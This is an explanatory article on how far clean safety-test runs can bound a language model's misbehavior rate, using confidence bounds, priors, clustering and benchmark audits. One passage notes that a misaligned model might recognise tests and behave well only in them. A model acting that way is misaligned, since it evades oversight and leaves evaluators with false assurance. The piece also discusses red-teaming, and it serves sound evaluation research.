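# Bounding the chance that a misaligned model passes its tests: clean samples, confidence bounds and rare-event estimation

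## What is being bounded when a model passes a safety test?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far, so the same question can get different answers. Before releasing a model, developers run safety evaluations, in which they give it prompts or simulated tasks, and a person or a program checks the responses for things the model should not do, such as helping with a crime or deceiving the user. AI safety researchers call a model misaligned when it acts on aims that its developers did not intend. A misaligned model may misbehave only rarely. If it misbehaves once in ten thousand conversations, a test of a thousand conversations will most likely find no misbehavior.

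Medicine has faced the same problem. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that early drug approvals treated the absence of adverse events in small trials as evidence of safety, and that thalidomide was among the failures that followed. Researchers kept running trials but learned to calculate how strong a conclusion each one could support. The same calculation works for language models if the evaluator first defines what counts as one trial.

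In a trial, the evaluator draws an input from a stated distribution, the model responds under stated sampling settings, and a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides whether the output counts as a failure. The misbehavior rate, p, is the probability that one such trial ends in failure. A clean run is a series of n trials in which the judge recorded no failure. Each trial passes with probability 1 − p, so if the trials are independent the probability that all of them pass is

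(1 − p)^n

This is the false-pass probability: the chance that a model with misbehavior rate p completes the test without a recorded failure.

If p is 1 in 10,000, a model will complete 1,000 trials without misbehaving about 90% of the time, 10,000 trials about 37% of the time, and 30,000 trials about 5% of the time. Public test sets are much smaller than 10,000 prompts. AdvBench, a widely cited collection of harmful requests, has 520, and Kaur calculates that a model with this misbehavior rate would complete a test of that size without misbehaving 94.9% of the time.

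Deployment repeats the trial many more times. Over N uses that resemble the test trials, the expected number of failures is Np, and the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The model that passed 10,000 trials would produce about 100 failures in its first million uses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a rarer failure, one in a million, in a system that receives a million queries a day, which gives an expected one harmful output a day. The paper also equates the probability of at least one failure with Np, which is a good approximation only when Np is well below 1. Here Np is 1 for a single day, and the probability is about 63%, rising to more than 99.9% over a week. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that large-scale use can turn low-probability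 events into "eventual certainties". For some behaviors a single occurrence would be too many, and Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give this as a reason to care about failures too rare to show up in training.

The misbehavior rate describes a single trial, and the false-pass probability describes a whole test taken by a model with an assumed rate. Neither gives the probability that a model that has passed is misaligned, which is what a developer would most like to know. Suppose a model has just completed 10,000 clean trials. A model with p = 1 in 10,000 would do the same 37% of the time, but this does not mean there is a 37% chance that the tested model has that rate. Estimating that chance also requires a judgment of how plausible misalignment was before the test, which the trials do not supply.

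The formula also concerns only recorded behavior, which doesn't settle whether a model is misaligned. A model with no bad aims can fail a trial by mistake, and a misaligned model can have a misbehavior rate of zero on the test's inputs if it recognises tests and behaves well in them.

### The rate belongs to the whole setup

The failure rate that an evaluation observes depends on the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol. An evaluator can change the rate by changing any of the last four, even if the model stays the same. Kaur therefore rejects the common habit of speaking of the failure rate as a fixed attribute of the model.

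The wording of a query can greatly change how likely a model is to answer it harmfully. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rephrase 309 harmful queries 25 times each, without trying to trick the models under test. For a query about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the probability that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, would answer harmfully. It was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the worst of the 25 paraphrases. They could not have checked the lower estimate by counting failures within their budget. Even so, the two estimates differ by six orders of magnitude, so it makes little sense to quote a failure rate without the prompts it applies to.

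Sampling settings also change the rate, usually by less. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero it always takes the most likely one, and higher values give unlikely tokens more of a chance. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sampled the same prompts 100 times at each of several temperatures and found overall failure rates of about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, give a starker case with one model and one prompt. Sampling produced no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0, so an evaluator who tested only at 0.7 would have reported a clean run.

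The failure rate p also depends on the judge, which decides what counts as a failure. In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked a model to list Python packages for breaking into a neighbor's Wi-Fi, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three names, among them Scapy, a general tool for handling network traffic. Some of the answers counted as failures warned that such hacking is illegal and then named Scapy. Under this judge, p is the rate at which the model mentions certain words, which may or may not track how much it helps someone break into a network. A stricter judge raises p. A judge that misses failures is worse, because it records them as clean trials. If it catches only half of them, our example model, which fails one trial in 10,000 on average, passes 10,000 trials about 61% of the time instead of 37%.

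Testers also need to state what unit they are counting. Kaur gives the example of the model card for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model, which reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card did not include the number of bad responses. Readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience. The choice of unit matters even more in interactive testing, where Kaur counts a hundred probes by an expert as one trial if the expert adapts each probe to the last reply.

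All this limits what a clean run can show about deployment. The failures may sit among inputs that the test almost never draws and that users send all the time, in which case a low rate on the test is compatible with nearly any rate outside it. Kaur compared AdvBench and a second benchmark with some 9,000 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts roughly three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. (Those queries came from ordinary use. How well the benchmarks match the prompts of actual attackers is unknown.)

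Researchers have responded to the mismatch in opposite ways. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a second model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into prompts, so that everyone can test against exactly the same distribution. They warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often a failure occurs in deployment. OpenAI's researchers aim for realism instead in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They take the opening parts of past user conversations, stripped of identifying details, have the new model write the next response, and audit it. A developer can then state an expected misbehavior rate before release and compare it with the rate users encounter afterwards. Eshra and colleagues note that this approach loses resolution once the behavior is rare enough, because it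 still relies on failures turning up.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

The same misbehavior rate can result from different patterns of failure. For any prompt x, let q(x) be the probability that the model fails on it, given the randomness in how it answers. The misbehavior rate p is then the average of q(x) over the input distribution. Suppose again that p is 1 in 10,000. The model might fail every time on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others, in which case failure is rare over inputs. Or it might have the same 1-in-10,000 chance of failing on every prompt, in which case failure is rare over outputs. Real models presumably show a mix of the two patterns.

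A test that draws a fresh prompt for every trial cannot distinguish these two patterns, so the false-pass probability is the same for both. But suppose the evaluator draws only 1,000 prompts and samples ten answers to each. If the failure is rare over outputs, the 10,000 answers are independent chances to catch it, and the model passes 37% of the time. If it is rare over inputs, the repeats add no information, because a prompt either always fails or never does. The model then passes 90% of the time, the same as with one answer per prompt.

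Wu and Hilton isolate the case of rare inputs. They run their models at temperature zero, so each input has exactly one output and the only randomness is in which input is drawn. Angell and colleagues, like Nazeri and colleagues, instead fix the prompt and study how often random decoding leads to harm. Broadwater's figures average over many prompts, so they combine both sources of randomness. The 5.5% at temperature zero, where answers hardly vary, may come largely from a small group of prompts on which the model fails nearly every time.

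The common practice of taking one answer per prompt misses failures that are rare among a model's possible answers. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful queries, none of which used a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards). When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the queries. Over 10,000 random samples per query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the queries. For Olmo-3-7B, the model that did best, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

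These figures call for caution because part of the jump reflects the change from likeliest answers to random ones, and because the judge was a language model, which the researchers concede can make mistakes. By the exposure formula, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of queries as having drawn harm, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The differences between models suggest that judge error is not the main explanation, since the same judge flagged less than a fifth of the queries to Olmo-3-7B. Still, anyone measuring very rare failures needs a judge whose errors are rarer than those failures.

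### Finding, estimating and bounding

A single failure, meaning one input and one output that the judge counts against the model, proves that p is above zero and gives developers something to repair. Red teaming aims to find such failures by having people or programs search for prompts that make a model misbehave. Eshra and colleagues describe how the search shifts towards prompts that succeed, so its results no longer show how probable those prompts were in the original distribution. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Kaur proposes running the same search on a model known to have the flaw and measuring how often it succeeds, but laboratories seldom report this figure.

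An estimate is a number meant to lie close to p, and it can sometimes be made without observing a failure. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a cryptographic function that scrambles any text into a string of 256 bits. It is infeasible to find an input that yields a particular string chosen in advance, but the probability of getting that string is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Counting failures is a much less precise method. When p is far below 1/n, it almost always gives an estimate of zero, whether p is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

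An upper bound, at a stated level of confidence, is a value that the true rate exceeds only if the data were unusually lucky. It follows directly from the false-pass probability. A model with a rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher would get through 30,000 independent trials without a failure at most 5% of the time, so a clean run of that length puts a 95% upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on p. The "rule of three" approximates this bound as 3/n for n clean trials. An estimate without a bound can be close on average and still be far too low for the model under review, which could lead to releasing a model whose true rate is too high.

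An experiment by Nazeri and colleagues shows how far apart these achievements can be. They asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for the ingredients of an explosive, again used a list of words as the judge, and allowed each method about 1,000 generated tokens. At temperature 1.0, direct sampling (running the model normally and counting failures) found none, so its estimate was zero, with a 95% confidence interval reaching up to 5.2%. A guided search through the model's possible answers did find failures, and adding up their probabilities showed that the rate was at least about 4 in 10 million. That lower bound is certain for the chosen judge and settings. But the search did not lower the 5.2% upper limit, which is more than 100,000 times the lower bound.

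## How many clean trials bound a misbehavior rate?

The rule of three for a 95% upper bound comes from setting the false-pass probability to 5% and solving for the misbehavior rate:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is close to 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

After n clean trials, the exact 95% upper bound on the misbehavior rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For a thousand trials, this is 0.299%.

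The rule became popular through medicine. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in their 1983 paper "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) return to one of its examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. A contrast agent that radiologists have used for years causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167. By the rule of three, its risk could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper bounds ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

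The rule of three, 3/n, slightly overstates the exact bound, so it errs on the safe side. In *Letters to the Editor* (Browne and Eddings, 2002), Browne puts the excess at 7.8% for 20 trials and a little over 2% for 80, and proposes 3/(n + 1.7) as a closer fit. He also misstates the exact formula as 1 − 0.95^(1/n), which would make the bound about 58 times too low; Winkler's reply corrects it. *A modified rule of three for the one-sided binomial confidence interval* (Turpin, Patin and colleagues, 2023) offers a refinement equivalent to replacing 3/n with 1 − e^(−3/n). With thousands of trials, all these formulas except the misstated one give nearly the same bound.

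To plan a test, the evaluator solves the same equation for n. If α is the acceptable false-pass probability (0.05 for 95% confidence), the number of clean trials needed to put an upper bound of p on the rate is

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number.

| Upper bound wanted | Clean trials at 95% confidence | Clean trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
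| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes 54% more trials, while making the bound ten times tighter takes ten times as many. At 95% confidence, a clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts can support a bound of 0.57%, and one on the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed, with 2,100 questions, can support 0.14%.

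Many models that meet the target will fail a test of the minimum length given in the table. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial*, advises anyone who wants a bound of 1 in 1,000 to run 3,000 trials and "hope for the best". A model whose true rate is half that target would pass only about 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, its rate would have to be about 28 times lower than the target.

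### After one or two failures

If the test does record failures, the evaluator can still calculate an upper bound. The standard method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, looks for the rate at which the model would have only a 5% chance of failing as few times as it did. For one failure in n trials, the equation is

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

The left side adds the probability of no failures to the probability of exactly one. For large n, the bound is about 4.74/n after one failure and 6.30/n after two. Scholz shows that for k failures the bound is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which a spreadsheet can compute.

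With 3,000 trials, the upper bound is 0.10% after no failures, 0.16% after one and 0.21% after two. An evaluator who wanted to allow one failure and still claim a bound of 0.10% would need about 4,740 trials.

The evaluator has to choose that number before the test starts. Suppose they plan 2,995 trials, see one failure, and then extend the test to 4,740, counting it as a pass if no more failures appear. The option to extend raises the chance that a model with a misbehavior rate of 1 in 1,000 passes from 5% to about 7.6%. If a developer instead responds to each failed test with a fix that changes nothing and then runs a new test of 2,995 trials, the same model has a 40% chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts. A developer who reported only the last test would still claim 95% confidence.

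Reports also differ in whether they use one-sided or two-sided intervals, which changes the upper limit. All the bounds above put the whole 5% error on the upper side, because the concern is that the true rate is higher than the observed one. Many programs default to a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side and gives an upper limit of 3.69/n after a clean run. Kaur calculates a two-sided interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the 4 of 328 prompts in the Claude 2 model card.

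### What "95% confidence" means

The 95% means that if evaluators applied the method to many models, the upper bound would be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of tests, whatever the true rates were. It doesn't mean that, after a clean run, there is a 95% probability that the model's rate is below the bound. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that people commonly misread confidence intervals in this way. A credible interval does give such a probability, but it requires a prior, a statement of how probable each rate was before the test.

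Suppose a thousand developers each submit a model that misbehaves slightly more often than once in a thousand trials, and each model goes through 2,995 trials. About 50 models will produce a clean run. Their reports will all give a 95% upper bound of 1 in 1,000, and all will be wrong. This is consistent with 95% confidence, because the bound is wrong in only 5% of the tests. If none of the models ever misbehaved, every run would be clean and every report would be right. A reader can't tell from the confidence level alone which of these situations is closer to the truth.

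Scholz points out that such a statement contains two probabilities. The rate p is the risk of misbehavior in future use under the same conditions, while the 5% is the risk that the evaluator has drawn a wrong conclusion from the data. Raising the confidence level reduces only the second risk.

The upper bound is also not a best guess, since the rate that best fits a clean run is zero. A common compromise, which Scholz discusses, is to pretend that the next trial would have failed and report 1/(n + 1). That is a reasonable guess, but it has only 63% confidence as an upper bound. Eddings, in the letter printed with Browne's, interprets the 95% bound as the rate at which a clean run is one-twentieth as probable as it would be if the model never failed. This interpretation needs neither repeated tests nor a prior.

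A developer who reports many bounds at once needs a higher confidence level for each one. With twenty categories of harm and a 95% bound for each, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 64% if the tests are independent. Dividing the 5% equally among the categories, so that each bound has at most a 0.25% chance of being too low, keeps the overall chance at or below 5%. This raises the bound after n clean trials from about 3/n to about 6/n.

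### Bounds that start from a prior

To say that p is below some value with 95% probability, the evaluator must choose a prior. The usual choice is a beta distribution because it makes the calculation easy. A Beta(a, b) prior becomes Beta(a, b + n) after n clean trials. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Jovanovic and Levy showed in 1997 that it gives a 95% bound of about 3/(n + 1), nearly the same as the rule of three. They also considered Beta(1, b) priors that favor low rates, for which the bound is about 3/(n + b). Raising b by one has the same effect as adding one clean trial.

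The agreement with 3/n depends on the choice of prior. Statisticians often prefer the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), because it gives consistent answers whether one works with the rate or a transformation of it, such as the odds. It puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does, which lowers the bound after a clean run to about 1.9/n. The choice also affects predictions. After 10,000 clean trials, the expected number of failures in the next million uses is about 100 under the uniform prior and about 50 under the Jeffreys prior.

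Winkler and colleagues show that the disagreement can be much worse. As the prior's two parameters shrink together towards zero, so does the 95% bound after a clean run, even if n is only 10. All of these priors are supposed to express ignorance, and they lead to similar answers when the data include plenty of failures and successes, but after a clean run the answer depends heavily on which one is used. They also put half their probability on rates above 50%, which nobody would believe of a new drug, or of a language model that has handled ordinary requests without trouble.

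Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend using a prior based on real knowledge. For the new contrast agent, they take the old agent's risk, 0.15%, as the expected value and assume a 95% chance that the true risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients without a reaction, their 95% bound is 0.11%, one-sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure. Most of that improvement comes from the prior, which had already put the bound at 0.75% before any patients were counted. Radiologists can justify this prior from their long record with a similar product. An evaluator testing a new model for misalignment has much less evidence to base a prior on, and would be assuming much of what the test is meant to find out if they based it on earlier, well-behaved models.

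Eddings objects to representing ignorance with any probability distribution, although he accepts that decisions call for realistic priors. Winkler replies that decisions usually have to be made, and that analysts should commit to a prior and show how the answer changes under reasonable alternatives. Showing these alternatives is essential for a clean run.

A prior can also help when the rate feeds into a further calculation, where a high value is not always the cautious one. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for certain rare metabolic disorders in a screening program that had given about 13,000 correct negatives. Setting the false-positive rate at its rule-of-three upper bound gives a 1.8% chance that she had a disorder. That is about a third of the 5.3% chance given by the average rate under a prior based on medical advice.

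### Why the usual error bars vanish

Reports on language models that include error bars usually calculate them in a way that fails on a clean run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the standard approach, which relies on the central limit theorem: averages over many independent trials follow an approximately normal distribution. If r is the observed failure rate, the standard error is

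√(r(1 − r)/n)

and the 95% interval is r plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. After a clean run r is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. Ten clean trials and ten million give the same result, apparent certainty that the model never fails.

Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing trials at random from the recorded ones, has the same problem, because redrawing from a record with no failures always produces another record with no failures. In medicine, *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that the common approximations cannot be used when a study finds no adverse events, and that such studies often reported no interval.

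Bowyer and colleagues tested the normal approximation on simulated evaluations with known success rates. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The simulation drew success rates evenly between 0 and 1, so most of the simulated models failed often. The approximation is much worse for rare failures. A model that misbehaves on average once in a thousand trials has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure. The interval then contains only zero and misses the true rate, so its coverage is below 10%. Even with 1,000 trials, coverage cannot exceed 63%. In their title, Bowyer and colleagues warn against using the method with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but for rare failures the expected number of failures matters more than the number of trials.

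Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a different approximation whose upper bound stays above zero after a clean run. They consider the exact Clopper–Pearson method too cautious because its intervals are on average wider than necessary. Their advice is sensible for estimating a model's accuracy but less convincing for bounding a rare danger. The one-sided 95% Wilson bound after n clean trials is about 2.7/n, and a model with exactly that misbehavior rate would pass 6.7% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Scholz, who has accidents and dangerous defects in mind, prefers the exact method and treats its extra caution as a bonus.

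### When the trials are not independent

Everything so far assumes independent trials. If an evaluator samples m answers to each of n prompts, and failures concentrate on some prompts, the nm answers carry less information than nm independent trials. Miller warns against pooling them as though they were independent.

Statisticians measure the dependence with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. For rare failures it has a simple interpretation: ρ is roughly the chance that a second answer to a prompt fails, given that the first one did. The effective number of trials, meaning the number of independent trials that would carry about as much information, is then

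nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, every answer counts as a separate trial, so the effective number of trials is nm. If ρ is 1, all answers to a prompt agree, so the effective number is n, the number of prompts.

Suppose an evaluator samples 300 prompts 10 times each and sees no failures in 3,000 answers. Treating the answers as independent gives an upper bound of 0.1%. But a model that always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the others has a misbehavior rate of 1%, ten times that bound. It passes whenever none of the 300 prompts is in the bad 1%, which happens with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. If the 3,000 trials were independent, a model with a 1% rate would pass less than once in ten trillion tests. The correct bound for this pattern of failure is 3/300, or 1%.

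Real models will usually fall between the extremes, where the formula is only approximate because it is based on variances, while a false pass depends on the probability of seeing no failures. Two models with the same misbehavior rate and the same ρ can therefore pass at very different rates. Suppose one model fails half the time on 2% of prompts and never on the rest, while another always fails on 0.5% of prompts and fails about 0.5% of the time on all the others. Both have a misbehavior rate of 1% and a ρ of about 0.5. With 300 prompts and 10 answers each, the formula gives about 550 effective trials and a false-pass probability of 0.4% for either model. The true probabilities are 0.23% for the first model and about 6 in 100 million for the second, which can fail on any prompt and so is almost certain to fail at least once during the test.

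The formula overstates the danger in both cases, and it generally will when failures are rare. Let X be the number of failures among the m answers to a prompt. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the probability of at least one failure is no smaller than (average of X)² / (average of X²). When mp is small, this bound is very nearly mp/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), the formula's implied chance of catching a failure. The formula is therefore cautious, provided the evaluator uses the right value of ρ. Kaur still advises against entering the effective number into the Clopper–Pearson method, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the failure probability varies from prompt to prompt according to a beta distribution.

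That model also needs a value for ρ, which a clean run cannot provide. Since ρ describes how often failures repeat, the evaluator needs some failures to estimate it. With none, the usual estimate is zero divided by zero, and Miller's corrected standard error for clustered questions is zero. Kaur's template for reporting results includes a ρ that is either estimated from the run or bounded from above, and after a clean run only the bound is possible.

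Setting ρ to 1 is always safe. If a prompt fails with probability q, the chance that all m answers to it are clean is (1 − q)^m, which is never more than 1 − q. The average of 1 − q over prompts is 1 − p, where p is the model's misbehavior rate, so the model passes a test of n prompts with probability at most (1 − p)^n. The evaluator can therefore apply the rule of three to the number of prompts without knowing ρ. For 300 prompts sampled 10 times each, the bound is 1%. Assuming a ρ of 0.5 would lower it to 0.55%, and a ρ of 0.1 to 0.19%.

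There is little evidence for assuming a low ρ. Miller reports that on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems each translated into ten languages, accounting for the shared problems made the standard error 1.88 times larger. This corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28, but for mathematical mistakes, which are common. Kaur notes that, according to the Claude 2 card, about half of the sampled answers to one of the four flagged prompts were bad. If that were typical, ρ would be near 0.5. For a model that misbehaves whenever it sees a particular rare trigger, ρ would be close to 1. A Bayesian model can treat ρ as uncertain, but after a clean run its result depends heavily on the prior chosen for ρ.

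Using each prompt only once avoids the problem. With 3,000 independently drawn prompts and one answer to each, the upper bound is 0.1% however the failures are spread across prompts. Sampling a prompt again helps show how the model behaves on it, and sometimes the evaluator has no more prompts, but for a fixed number of answers, new prompts are better for bounding the average rate.

The prompts must also be independent. In many test sets they are not, because authors often write them from a limited number of templates or paraphrase the same request several times. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per family and a ρ of only 0.1, the effective number of trials is about 29% of the number of prompts. If the evaluator cannot justify assuming a ρ that low, the safe choice is to count each family as one trial. A set of 3,000 prompts built from 300 independently chosen templates, ten from each,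 then supports the same 1% bound as 300 prompts sampled ten times each.

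## How far should a clean run change belief that a model is misaligned?

Neither the false-pass probability nor a confidence bound gives the chance that a model is misaligned. Bayes' theorem does, by combining the clean run with how plausible misalignment was before the test. In the simplest case, the model has either a dangerous misbehavior rate p1 or an acceptable rate p0. A clean run of n independent trials has probability (1 − p1)^n if the rate is dangerous and (1 − p0)^n if it is acceptable. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

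[(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]^n

The evaluator multiplies the prior odds that the model is dangerous by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near zero almost rules out the dangerous rate.

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is misaligned, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. The developer assumes that a misaligned model would fail once in 1,000 trials on average and that an aligned model would never fail. After 1,000 clean trials, the likelihood ratio is 0.999^1000, or 0.37, and the probability of misalignment falls to about 3.9%. After 10,000 clean trials, the probability is about 5 in a million. But if a misaligned model would fail only once in a million trials, 1,000 clean trials give a likelihood ratio of 0.999, and the probability stays at about 10%.

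A developer will rarely know which of these rates to expect. If they split the 10% equally between the two, 1,000 clean trials lower the probability of misalignment to 7.1% and 10,000 lower it to 5.2%. More clean trials then barely lower it until the total approaches a million, because nearly all of the remaining probability is on the lower rate, which the test can hardly detect with fewer trials.

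### The limits of a benchmark

Kaur uses this likelihood ratio to work out what safety benchmarks can establish. The paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a company's research group, and Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and follows from the zero-failure bound of 1983. Its central idea is the evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between acceptable and elevated risk on a fixed testing budget. With a fixed set of prompts, a clean run is the strongest evidence of safety, so the ceiling for safety is the likelihood ratio of the longest clean run the budget allows.

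Kaur usually sets the acceptable rate at half the dangerous one, since safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. If r is the acceptable rate divided by the dangerous rate, and the evaluator wants to multiply the odds of danger by τ or less, the number of clean trials needed is

n ≈ −ln τ / (p1(1 − r))

At a dangerous rate of 1%, 138 clean trials halve the odds that the model is misaligned, and 458 cut them by a factor of ten. At 0.1%, the same reductions take 1,386 and 4,602 trials. A clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts therefore divides the odds by about 14 at the 1% rate, but by only 1.3 at the 0.1% rate.

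The same formula gives the lowest dangerous rate at which a clean run can still have the desired effect. With at most N affordable trials, this is

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r))

Kaur takes N to be 100,000, so a clean run can halve the odds of misalignment only if the dangerous rate is above about 1 in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur advises developers to look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

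The algebra is correct, but the boundary depends on the assumed sampling limit and on r. Angell and colleagues sampled about 3 million answers from each model, although to only 313 prompts, so 100,000 is not a hard limit. Compared with using a model that fails half as often as the dangerous one, using a model that never fails halves the number of trials needed, and using one that fails 90% as often multiplies it by five. A clean run that cannot distinguish a failure rate from half that rate still supports an upper bound on the failure rate.

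Kaur chooses τ by weighing the harm of releasing an unsafe model against the harm of an unnecessary delay. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as harmful and the prior odds of danger are O, then τ = 1/(L × O). With L at 100 and even prior odds, the odds have to fall by a factor of 100, which takes 915 clean trials at a dangerous rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. With the same L, the developer with a 10% prior and an alternative that never fails needs about 2,400 clean trials if a misaligned model fails once in 1,000, and 2.4 million if it fails once in a million. These calculations hold L fixed as the rate falls, which makes sense only if a single failure would be catastrophic. Otherwise, releasing a model that fails less often should also do less harm.

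### Comparing a clean run with one failure

Kaur also compares a clean run with a run that contains exactly one failure. The likelihood ratio for one failure in n trials is

(1/r) × [(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]^(n−1)

A clean run and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the dangerous rate is about ln(1/r)/(2n(1 − r)), which is 0.133% for 520 prompts and r = 0.5. Kaur concludes that the clean run is stronger evidence above this rate and the single failure is stronger below it. In Kaur's example of a 1% rate, the clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence.

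This is correct but easy to misread. At a dangerous rate of 1%, one failure in 520 trials is also evidence of safety, since the dangerous model would fail 5.2 times on average and the acceptable one 2.6 times. The clean run divides the odds of danger by about 14, and the single failure divides them by about 7. The "1.4 times" is the ratio of the logarithms of these factors. Kaur notes that a single failure switches from evidence of danger to evidence of safety at twice the crossing rate, about 0.27%, but not where the paper first presents the comparison. A clean run outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the dangerous rate is between 0.133% and 0.27%. At 0.2%, for example, the clean run divides the odds by 1.7, while one failure multiplies them by 1.2.

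When failure rates are very low, one failure can at most double the odds that the model is dangerous, because the acceptable model fails half as often as the dangerous one. One failure can be much stronger evidence if the evaluator wants to know whether the model can produce a harmful output at all. If the procedure would report such an output from an incapable model only 5% of the time, one reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable by up to 20, and a clean run hardly changes them.

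### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur applies the false-pass formula to eight widely used suites. The table shows five of them.

| Suite | Prompts | Chance of a false pass at a 1% rate | Chance of a false pass at a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | below 0.1% | 12.2% |

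Seven of the eight suites keep the false-pass probability below 5% for a model that fails 1% of the time, but none does for a model that fails 0.1% of the time. The suites are worse at comparing two models. If one model fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15% with XSTest to 59% with SafetyBench. Raising that chance to 80% would require about 3,700 prompts for each model.

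The audit depends only on the size of each suite and on failure rates that Kaur assumes. It also treats the prompts as independent, which makes the suites look more informative than they are. The smallest and largest suites in the table do not test for harmful behavior. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. In a preliminary review of nine developers' reports, Kaur found only one harm rate published with exact counts of both failures and trials.

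### Attack success is a poor measure of a test

Kaur's most useful advice concerns test design. Let q1 be the probability that a procedure draws harm from a dangerous model and q0 the probability that it draws harm from an acceptable one. After n clean repetitions, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n

Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of 9. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to have the same effect for a dangerous rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The success rate against dangerous models is 90% in both cases, so an evaluator cannot work out from that rate alone how much a clean result should change the odds.

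These rates are invented for illustration. Kaur also overstates the contrast in one place, claiming that one discriminating campaign and five of the other kind differ by two orders of magnitude, although the paper's own figures are 3.17 and 2.92 bits (one bit halves the odds). The principle still holds, but to apply it the evaluator needs to run the procedure on a model known to be dangerous, and needs models known to be acceptable to find q0 or at least an upper bound on it.

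### How severely has the test probed the claim?

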